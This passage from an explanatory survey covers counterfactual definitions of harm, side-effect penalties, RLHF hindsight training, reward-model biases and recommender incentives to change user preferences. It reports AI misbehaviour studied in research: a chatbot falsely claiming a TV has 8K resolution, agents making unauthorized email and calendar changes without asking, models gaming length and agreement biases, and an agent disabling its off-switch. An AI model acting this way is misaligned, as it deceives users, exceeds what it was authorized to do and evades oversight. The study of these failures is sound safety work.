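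Choosing the baseline also takes judgment. If Alice considers giving Bob her golf clubs and then keeps them, he is worse off than if she had given them to him. It seems wrong to call this harm, and the formula doesn't if the baseline is that Alice keeps her clubs. But if Alice works in a shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the natural baseline is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him. Similarly, a doctor who fails to give a standard treatment may harm a patient, while a passer-by who does nothing does not. The difference depends on what each person owed the patient, which can't be determined from medical data.

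### Harm as causing a bad outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the baseline action with a default utility, the level of well-being that a person can reasonably expect. An action harms someone if:

1. the outcome is worse for them than the default, and
2. the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their test for causation comes from Halpern's theory of actual causation. To check whether an action caused an outcome, we imagine a different action and may hold any other variables at their actual values. Holding Eve's inaction fixed shows that Alice's theft caused Bob's loss, so nobody has to choose a path. Not receiving a gift that Bob had no reason to expect does not count as a loss, because his outcome is no worse than the default.

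Beckers and colleagues also define strict harm, which excludes cases where the alternative would have led to something worse. In their example, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over. The self-driving car steers into the safety fence and injures him. If its only other option was to carry on and injure him more severely, it harmed him but not strictly, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that he could have steered around the stationary car if the system had alerted him. Adding this option to the model makes the harm strict. The two sides disagree about which options the car had, and the definition does not settle that dispute.

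The table compares the two approaches. The last two rows give the expected harm of the drugs from the start of this section.

| Case | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Alice steals clubs that Eve would have stolen | Harm, if the path through Eve is left out | Harm |
| Alice keeps clubs she might have given away | No harm, if keeping them is the baseline | No harm, if Bob had no reason to expect them |
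| Car hits a fence to avoid a worse crash | No total harm compared with carrying on | Harm, but not strict harm |
| Doctor gives the standard drug and the patient has a rare, severe reaction | Depends on whether the baseline is the standard drug or no drug | Harm |
| Officer leaves a drowning soldier who would have died anyway | No harm | Harm |
| Drug A | 0% | 16% |
| Drug B | 10% | 20% |

Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who follows clinical guidelines can never harm anyone if the baseline is the action those guidelines recommend. Richens and colleagues reply that this only means the recommended drug is no worse than itself, and that using no treatment as the baseline reveals the harm. Their reply works, but it again leaves the choice of baseline to the user.

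Richens and colleagues replied with a counterexample in which a soldier is drowning in a river watched by two enemy snipers. One will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. The soldier would have died whatever the officer did. But if we hold fixed that the first sniper did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's inaction counts as a cause of the death and therefore as harm. Allowing variables to be held fixed gives the right answer about Alice and Eve but seems to give the wrong one here.

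The figures for the drugs come from Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, who measure the amount of harm as

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

where o is the actual outcome, o′ is the better one, and d is the default utility, here that of a cured patient. If several alternatives would have been better, the largest difference counts. Everyone who dies on drug B dies because of the drug, even those whom the disease would have killed later, so B harms 20%. Drug A harms the patients who die on it but would have survived on B. If the effects of the two drugs are independent, that is 80% of the 20% who die, or 16%.

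It is odd to call this harm if no doctor could have known which patients needed drug B. Richens and colleagues point out that medicine usually measures a drug's harm against a placebo, not against the best treatment for each patient. Beckers and colleagues object that if the baseline is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, which would make doing nothing preferable to drug B. This objection is strong against an agent that only minimizes harm, but weaker against one that maximizes U − λh. Such an agent prefers no treatment to drug B only if 0.5 > 0.8 − 0.1λ, which means λ must be above 3.

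The two approaches can also differ on whether to sacrifice one person to save others. Suppose a hospital could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor, Billy, for his organs. If the baseline is leaving Billy alone, the gain from killing him is 5 − (1 + λ), so a harm-averse agent would kill him if λ were below 4. Beckers and colleagues set the default at each person's current state of health and choose the action with the least harm, which spares Billy. But this works only if the five patients' approaching deaths count as part of their current state. Beckers and colleagues also suggest penalizing policies that concentrate harm on one identifiable person or group, which would protect Billy more directly.

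Their definition also takes more computation, because checking for actual causation can mean trying every combination of variables to hold fixed. They expect most models of harm to be small enough for this search. Richens and colleagues reply that even their own simple dosing model has infinitely many possible doses and outcomes, so nobody could check them all.

### Ranking more than two treatments

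When there are several treatments, a doctor might compare them in pairs and switch whenever a new treatment would help more patients than it harmed. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) uses a hypothetical tuberculosis example to show that this rule can lead the doctor back to the treatment they started with. The numbers in brackets rank the outcomes from worst to best.

| Treatment | Less common or equally common result | Other result |
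|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 keep a latent infection (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis (2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 5/6 develop less resistant tuberculosis (3) |

Strong antibiotics give a better result than no treatment for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients. Weak antibiotics give a better result than strong ones for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients. But leaving patients untreated gives a better result than weak antibiotics for between 2/3 and 5/6 of them. A doctor who followed the rule could switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

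The circle arises because the rule counts people without measuring how much each gains or loses, so avoiding death counts the same as avoiding nausea. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which always gives a consistent ranking once someone has assigned a value to each outcome. But they show that different reasonable-looking values can put the three treatments in any order.

This is a strong objection to counting victims in pairwise comparisons, but not to the objective U − λh. That objective accounts for the size of each loss and compares every treatment with the same baseline, so each treatment gets a single score and the ranking cannot be circular. Changing the baseline can still change the ranking. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* explains that such preferences can still look inconsistent if we leave out what would have happened under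 the other options.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to decisions made in sequence. At each step, it calculates the share of people in the current state who would do worse on an action than on an alternative, even though the action does better on average. As with a single treatment, the data usually give only bounds on this share, and in a long treatment this uncertainty arises at every step.

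### Penalties for side effects

To measure harm, a designer must know whose welfare is at stake and how to score it. A robot that fetches a cup might break a vase that nobody thought to mention. Researchers have therefore proposed general penalties for side effects, which discourage an agent from changing what is possible later. The agent maximizes its task reward minus the penalty multiplied by a weight, β.

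Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind introduced relative reachability in 2018. It penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been in a baseline:

penalty = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(0, R(s′_t, s) − R(s_t, s))

Here s_t and s′_t are the actual and baseline states at time t, and |S| is the number of possible states. In an environment without randomness, R(x, s) is γⁿ, where n is the smallest number of steps from x to s and γ is slightly below 1. If s is unreachable from x, R(x, s) is zero.

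Suppose a vase can be on a table, on a shelf or broken, each possible change takes one step, and γ is 0.9. In the baseline, the vase stays on the table. If the robot moves it to the shelf, getting it back to the table takes one step, so the penalty is (1 − 0.9)/3, or about 0.03. If the robot breaks it, both intact states become unreachable, and the penalty is (1 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.63. The larger penalty gives the robot a reason to avoid breaking the vase without being told that vases matter.

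Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses a set of auxiliary goals instead of states:

penalty = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Q_i(s, a) is how well the agent can expect to do at auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Turner and colleagues also divide the penalty by a scaling term. The goals can be random, because breaking things tends to affect the agent's ability to achieve many goals.

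The absolute value makes the penalty apply to gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose people are about to switch the agent off, after which it could achieve nothing. If it disables the switch, it keeps an expected score of 0.8 on some auxiliary goal and incurs a penalty of 0.8. If the penalty counted only losses, it would be zero.

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed rewarding an agent for remaining able to do tasks that people might give it later. In an environment without randomness, the reward is proportional to

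Σ_i F(i) γ^max(n_i, n′_i)

where F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, n_i is the number of steps the task would take from the actual state, and n′_i is the number from the baseline state. Because the formula uses the larger number, the agent gets no credit for keeping a task possible that would have been impossible in the baseline.

### Agents that undo their own good work

The simplest baseline for these penalties is the starting state, but the world also changes without the agent. In one of Krakovna's test environments, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry person. Once the person eats the sushi, the starting state can no longer be reached, so an agent with this baseline has an incentive to take the sushi away, even though its task doesn't involve the sushi.

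Another option is to compare the actual state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. The agent then has no reason to interfere with the sushi, because the person would have eaten it anyway. But this baseline can lead an agent to reverse its own success. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt, and the agent gets a reward for moving it to a table. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would now be broken. Breaking it from the table would take three steps, one to put it back on the belt and two for the belt to carry it off the end. With γ = 0.9 and three possible states (on the table, on the belt or broken), the penalty is (1 − 0.9³)/3, or about 0.09. This is small, but it applies at every step while the vase is on the table. After collecting its reward, the agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt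 and letting it break.

A stepwise baseline removes this incentive by comparing the outcome of each action with what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. Once the vase is on the table, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent incurs a penalty only if it puts the vase back. To catch delayed effects, the agent has to simulate several steps after both acting and doing nothing. Otherwise, putting a vase on the belt would look harmless until the vase fell.

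Krakovna and colleagues found the predicted behavior in small grid worlds. Agents with a starting-state baseline interfered with the sushi, and agents with the inaction baseline put the vase back. Agents with the stepwise baseline avoided both problems.

The stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, has a different weakness. Suppose a robot has to open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The robot may accept the penalty for opening the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the robot does nothing, so the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to close the door. A baseline in which the robot had done nothing from the start would give it a reason, because the door would have stayed shut and the vase intact. But closing the door and putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt both bring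 the world closer to what it would have been without the robot. To encourage only the first, a designer has to specify which changes were the purpose of the task and which were by-products.

The future-task method uses a baseline to handle the sushi case. Krakovna and colleagues proved that, in environments without randomness, the method creates no incentive to interfere. In grid worlds, it prevented side effects better than penalizing irreversible actions. Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a more complex game in which agents build or remove patterns of cells and can easily destroy others by accident. A single randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects, with a modest drop in performance. These results are encouraging, but they all come from simple simulated worlds.

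The penalties also differ in how easily an agent can calculate them. Relative reachability sums over every possible state, which is feasible in a small grid but not in a house, where the agent would need an approximation. Attainable utility preservation requires only interventional predictions (the expected results of acting and of doing nothing), which an agent can learn by trial. Comparing the present with a world in which the agent had been inactive since the start is harder if chance plays a part. As in the boat example, both worlds need the same chance events, or the penalty will include changes the agent did not cause.

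### Side effects of language-model agents

Language-model agents that handle email and calendars can cause side effects too. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures these effects against a list of changes the user has authorized instead of a counterfactual baseline. Its benchmark has 201 office tasks, each with its own list. If a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, and it cancels that meeting and then the whole series, it has completed the task but also made an unauthorized change.

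Eleven models attempted every task once. They made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of the runs. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Goal met | Unauthorized changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met almost the same share of goals, but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes three times as often. A test that checked only whether agents finished the task would not have shown this difference.

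Most of the problem came from ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when two emails had that subject. The instructions told the models to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking 38.8% of the time. Among successful runs on the unambiguous tasks, only 4.1% included an unauthorized change. Unauthorized changes were about twice as common when the item was part of a series or thread, or had related items in another tool, as when it stood alone or involved outside recipients.

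A list of permissions is much easier to check than a counterfactual, because a program only has to compare the list with the log of what the agent did. But someone has to write a list for every task, and the list does not measure how much damage a change causes. An unnecessary comment on a support ticket and a confidential email to the wrong customer each count as one violation. An authorized email can also do harm that the list does not cover.

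Some safeguards check whether an action can be undone, as relative reachability does. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes POLAR, a system that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. The paper also describes the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, which lets developers label a tool as "destructive". These labels are only advisory, so an agent can ignore them.

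Researchers could also measure side effects counterfactually in a simulated office. The benchmark's checker already replays each agent's changes from the starting state, so researchers could leave out one change to see what the files and calendars would have looked like without it. The replay would not show what a customer would have done if they had never received the agent's email.

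## Counterfactuals in learning human preferences and limiting influence on people

Measuring harm requires a score for how good each result is for the person affected. Developers of language models usually derive such scores from people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A model trained this way may predict the consequences of its advice accurately and still give bad advice, because its training rewards answers that people rate highly, and people usually rate an answer before seeing its results.

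### Judging advice after its consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to value advice. Its foresight value is how well the user expects things to turn out after the conversation. Its hindsight value is how well things turn out on average according to a world model that ignores what the assistant said. An assistant can raise the foresight value with false promises, but they do not raise the hindsight value.

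Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works as follows:

1. A user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
2. A world model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the feature the user needed.
3. An evaluator who knows this outcome compares the interaction with another one.
4. Training makes the assistant more likely to behave as it did in the preferred interaction.

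The main test used a shop's chatbot. It could see the price and eight features of each of three products, while the customer had to ask about the features. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product without the required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

In one case, the customer needed 8K resolution. Two televisions had it, one for $1,438 and one for $1,860, so buying the first would score 1 and buying the second would score 0.77. A third cost $1,010, but its resolution was unspecified. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that the third television had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the one for $1,438.

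The table shows average results for Llama-2-7B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and gave the ratings, which run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback during training | Satisfaction rating | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by Llama-2-7B itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced nearly perfect ratings but much worse results than buying nothing. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots based on a different model, Llama-3-8B. Before people learned whether their purchase met the requirement, satisfaction was almost the same for both kinds of training (3.74 out of 5 with immediate feedback, 3.69 with hindsight). Afterward, it fell to 2.65 with immediate feedback and was 3.71 with hindsight. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product,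 was 64% with immediate feedback and 23% with hindsight.

Liang and colleagues argue that a wrong simulator does less damage than a misled customer, because the chatbot cannot change the simulator's errors by talking. This explains why hindsight still helped when the chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes. But the argument holds only if developers keep the conversation out of the simulator's input, since a simulator given the chatbot's claims may repeat them. Even an independent simulator can lead to bad advice. If it treats every unspecified resolution as 8K, training will reward the chatbot for recommending televisions with no listed resolution. The shop was also an easy case, because the simulator only had to check a list of features. Simulating the results of career advice would take many uncertain steps, and errors can build up over a long rollout.

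Consequences that come after the simulation ends also remain a problem. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and is weighted 10% less than the previous step's, the rewards after step 10 can add up to as much as 3.1 out of a possible 10, and those after step 50 to at most 0.05.

The chatbots trained with hindsight sometimes withheld information. When a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, the chatbot recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one, although another suitable model cost $770. The customer had no reason to complain, because the dishwasher met their needs and the feedback covered only the product they bought. To notice the loss, the evaluator would also have to know what would have happened with the cheaper model. Liang and colleagues tested a version that gives the evaluator this information, and its ratings aligned with the true scores.

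Hindsight can also change how evaluators judge single steps in a long task. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a judge rated how much each of an agent's actions contributed to its goal. The judge scored opening a microwave at 0.18 when it saw only the immediate result, but at 0.76 when it saw the whole task, in which the agent later heated a mug.

### Rewarding quality instead of length

Even careful evaluators cannot rate every answer, so RLHF depends on how the reward model generalizes from their choices. Most reward models assume that

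P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the score and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d). A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of being preferred. If people prefer thorough answers, and thorough answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to score length itself. The language model can then raise its score by padding.

Agreement with the user causes a similar problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where each model gave the correct answer the highest score. When the user suggested an answer, all five showed a significant bias toward agreeing, although the four newer models did much better than the oldest.

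A reward model that scores only quality would give an answer the same score if it had been longer or shorter but equally good. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that such counterfactual answers are hard to write, since cutting an answer from 100 words to 50 usually removes some of its content. The method therefore trains the reward model to give scores that are statistically independent of length. This independence is necessary for ignoring length but not sufficient, because a model that favored long answers to half the questions and short answers to the other half could also satisfy it.

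Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, have a language model write approximate counterfactuals. Their method, Crome, adds two kinds of pairs to the human comparisons:

1. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer to the question good, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an existing answer to make one attribute better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The better version gets the label "preferred".
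3. Separately, the method attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so the pair gets the label "tie".
4. A filter keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

If d is the difference between the two scores, with the preferred answer first, the reward model minimizes

−Σ_preferences log σ(d) − (λ/2) Σ_ties [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

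The first sum rewards a large lead for the better answer. The second is smallest when the scores are equal. For a tied pair with λ = 1, the loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 1.13 if they differ by 2 points.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, Crome averaged 87.8% with Gemma-2-9B as the base model. Ordinary training reached 81.2%, and an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, RRM, reached 82.5%. Most of the gain over RRM came from questions about safety and reasoning. With Qwen2.5-7B, the lead over RRM shrank to about 1 point, and accuracy on difficult conversations fell from 64.8% to 61.7%. In another test, each reward model chose the best of 32 answers to the same question. GPT-4 rated Crome's choice better in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, with ties in the rest.

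### When a rewrite changes more than one feature

A rewrite that removes a factual error may also shorten the answer. A reward model trained on the pair could then learn from the difference in length as well as the difference in accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues prove that their method can find what determines quality, but the proof assumes that changing a relevant attribute leaves the irrelevant ones alone, and they acknowledge that real rewrites often break this assumption. The tied pairs are meant to compensate by showing the same two answers in a context where their difference in length should not count. Every version of Crome with tied pairs did better than the version without them.

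The same problem can mislead researchers who use rewrites to test a reward model. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to change whether it started with a vowel. In one review that had started with a vowel, GPT-4o also corrected the typos, so the 2-point rise in its score, from −7.6 to −5.6, can't be attributed to the vowel alone.

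Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, restoring the original attribute, and compare the two rewrites:

effect of the vowel = score of second rewrite − score of first rewrite

The second rewrite started with a vowel again and scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero. Both texts in this comparison have corrected typos.

This works if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and their effect on the score does not depend on the attribute under study. Typo corrections probably meet both conditions, but changes to an answer's level of detail probably do not, because adding detail makes the answer longer and removing it makes the answer shorter.

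Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models and found that length had a much smaller effect than it appeared to have in simple comparisons of long and short answers. Part of the reported bias toward length may therefore come from other differences between the answers.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses no rewriting. It splits the reward model's internal summary of an answer into two parts and calculates the score from only one. A second network learns to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training removes whatever information makes this possible. The method reduced sensitivity to length and agreement, and improved the language models trained with it on mathematics and dialogue. But the objective separates features by whether they predict preferences, so if length predicts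 preferences in the data, the objective favors keeping it in the part that determines the score.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a penalty for every token it wrote. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. But accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. This is probably because expressing doubt takes extra words, and reward models already tend to favor confident answers.

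A benchmark with a fixed set of answers would not reveal this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on such a set can always distinguish removing a bias from shifting it to another feature, even if the evaluators know the true quality of every answer. Their proof constructs cases with identical benchmark results that differ only in the starting language model, and training improves some of these models but makes others worse.

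Developers can tell the difference by training a language model with the corrected reward and checking how correct, long and confident its new answers are, and how much they agree with users. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods, and none came with all the evidence needed. Even this check covers only the features developers thought to measure.

### Incentives to change what people want

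A perfect measure of what users want could still be a bad objective if the system can change what they want. Suppose a video site makes ten recommendations to a user who clicks on 60% of gardening videos and 50% of celebrity gossip videos. Each gossip video the site recommends raises the user's chance of clicking on the next one by 10 percentage points, up to 90%, while their interest in gardening stays the same. Ten gardening videos get 6 clicks on average. Ten gossip videos would get 5 if the user's interests never changed, but they get 8 because the user's interest in gossip grows. A recommender that maximizes clicks will therefore show gossip, although the user initially preferred gardening.

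Researchers represent such cases with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that mark the agent's decisions and the utilities it tries to maximize. In this example, one path runs directly from the recommendation to clicks, and another runs through the user's interests.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) uses these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. An agent that makes one decision has such an incentive over a variable X if, for every optimal policy and some alternative action a,

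E[U_{X_a} | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Here o is what the agent observes and U is its total utility. U_{X_a} is the utility it would get if X took the value it would have had under action a, while everything else followed from the agent's own choice. If we treat the ten recommendations as one decision, the best choice is gossip, which gets 8 clicks. If the user's interests instead developed as they would with gardening videos, gossip would get 5 clicks. The two numbers differ, so the recommender has a control incentive over the user's interests.

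A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path of arrows from the decision through X to the utility. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes the two requirements as the ability to influence X and a motive to do so. Designers can check for the path before they build the system, without knowing how strongly one variable affects another. Because the diagram leaves out the strength of these effects, it does not show how large the incentive is.

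*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) suggests removing the recommender's motive to change a user's opinions by rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Changing those opinions would then not increase its reward. But *Discovering Agents* (2022) objects that the system may still influence users in a goal-directed way, depending on how designers obtained the user model. For example, if they fitted the model to clicks from people influenced by earlier recommendations, its predictions may include that influence.

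The 2020 paper warns that a recommender with no incentive to change people's political opinions may still have an incentive to change a proxy for them, such as which online groups people join. If opinions follow group membership, the effect on opinions could be much the same.

### Removing the value gained through changed preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalize this redesign. They call part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to manipulate, as people's preferences are. The agent chooses its action a to maximize

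E[U_{a, Z_ā}]

where Z is the delicate part and Z_ā is how it would have developed under a default action ā. The agent gets credit for serving the user's preferences but not for changing them.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the "natural" course of Z: simulate it under a policy that designers trust, use a rule for how it normally changes, or freeze it at its current value. The table shows two of these choices for the video site. The trusted policy in the last column alternates between gardening and gossip, starting with gardening.

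| Recommendations | Clicks with actual interests | Clicks with frozen interests | Clicks with interests from the trusted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten gardening videos | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ten gossip videos | 8 | 5 | 7 |

If the user's interests are held fixed, gardening is the better choice. If they are instead the interests the user would have had under the alternating policy, gossip is again the better choice, because that policy would have increased the user's taste for gossip anyway. Both versions remove the incentive to change the user's interests, but they recommend different videos. As with baselines for side effects, someone has to decide which course of events counts as normal, and friends, advertising and other media are always changing people's interests.

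The objective also requires a correct causal model, which experiments cannot fully provide. Suppose gossip makes the user visit the site more often, and frequent visits both lead to more clicks and strengthen the taste for gossip. The objective then depends on how often someone would click if they visited frequently but their interests had developed as if they visited rarely. No experiment can produce that combination. Farquhar and colleagues note that, except for effects within a single time step, such quantities are not identifiable from experiments. A simulator can calculate them, but only by adding assumptions about how a user would behave under the unobserved combination.

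Removing an agent's incentive to influence people does not prevent it from influencing them. In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate takes the long path, because it gets no credit for clearing the short one. But if the person falls into the river by accident, this agent will take the short path.

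Farquhar and colleagues also simulated recommenders for ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever they saw. All three versions of the objective slowed the change in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Preferences still changed, somewhat even when recommendations were completely random. The method is therefore safe only where unintended influence does little harm. That condition is hard to prove, and it may not hold for a recommender whose most interesting content also radicalizes people.

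### Counterfactual fairness

Counterfactuals can also be used to check whether a system treats people differently because of their sex, race or another protected attribute. Kusner and colleagues introduced the idea in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with attribute A = a and other characteristics x,

P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | x, a)

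for every prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. In other words, the same person would have had the same chance of each prediction if they had belonged to another group.

Suppose discrimination lowers women's incomes by $10,000, so income is 60,000 + U for men and 50,000 + U for women, where U is everything else that affects income. A bank lends to anyone who earns more than $55,000, so a woman who earns $52,000 does not get a loan. Abduction gives U = 2,000, so as a man she would have earned $62,000 and received one. The decision is counterfactually unfair even though the bank never asks about sex. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) notes that gender also influences other features, so changing only her sex while keeping her income at $52,000 would miss the unfairness.

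One remedy is to use only information that the protected attribute does not affect. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) restates a result from the original paper that any such prediction is counterfactually fair. For example, the bank could lend to everyone whose U is above zero. The woman would then get a loan, but a man who earns $59,000 would not, because his U is −1,000. If repayment depends on actual income, the bank's predictions of repayment would also be less accurate, and the definition does not settle whether fairness is worth the lost accuracy.

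A more basic objection is that the definition treats group membership as something one can set from outside. A doctor can set a drug dose to 6 mg, but "setting" a woman's sex to male does not specify what would change, or when. If the change happens on the day of the application, she still earns $52,000 and the refusal looks fair, but if it happens at birth, she earns $62,000 in the model and the refusal looks unfair. A change at birth might also have given her a different education and career, and it is unclear in what sense she would be the same person. Race raises a further difficulty because belonging to a racial group may partly consist of being treated in certain ways. If it does, one cannot change a person's group and then ask how their treatment would change as a result.

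A defender can reply that people can intervene on what a decision-maker sees, for example by sending an employer two applications that are identical except for the name. This tests a clear question, whether the employer responds to the name, but it leaves out earlier discrimination that affected the applicant's qualifications.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) take this approach with language models in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender mentioned, and labeled each pair by whether the difference matters for a good answer. Standard reinforcement learning improved the answers overall but widened the differences in quality between groups. The reward model was partly responsible, because it gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man.

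One of their remedies compares both sets of answers under the same prompt. Suppose the reward model gives the answers to a woman's question an average of 5 points. The method takes the answers given to a man who asked the same question, changes words such as "he" to "she", and scores them as answers to the woman. If these answers average 6, she has been getting worse answers, and training penalizes the square of the 1-point gap. The method makes the same comparison under the man's prompt. Any bonus the reward model gives to one prompt applies to both sets of answers and cancels out. Demir and colleagues report that their methods reduced the differences between groups without lowering overall quality, and that the models still adapted their answers where race or gender was relevant.
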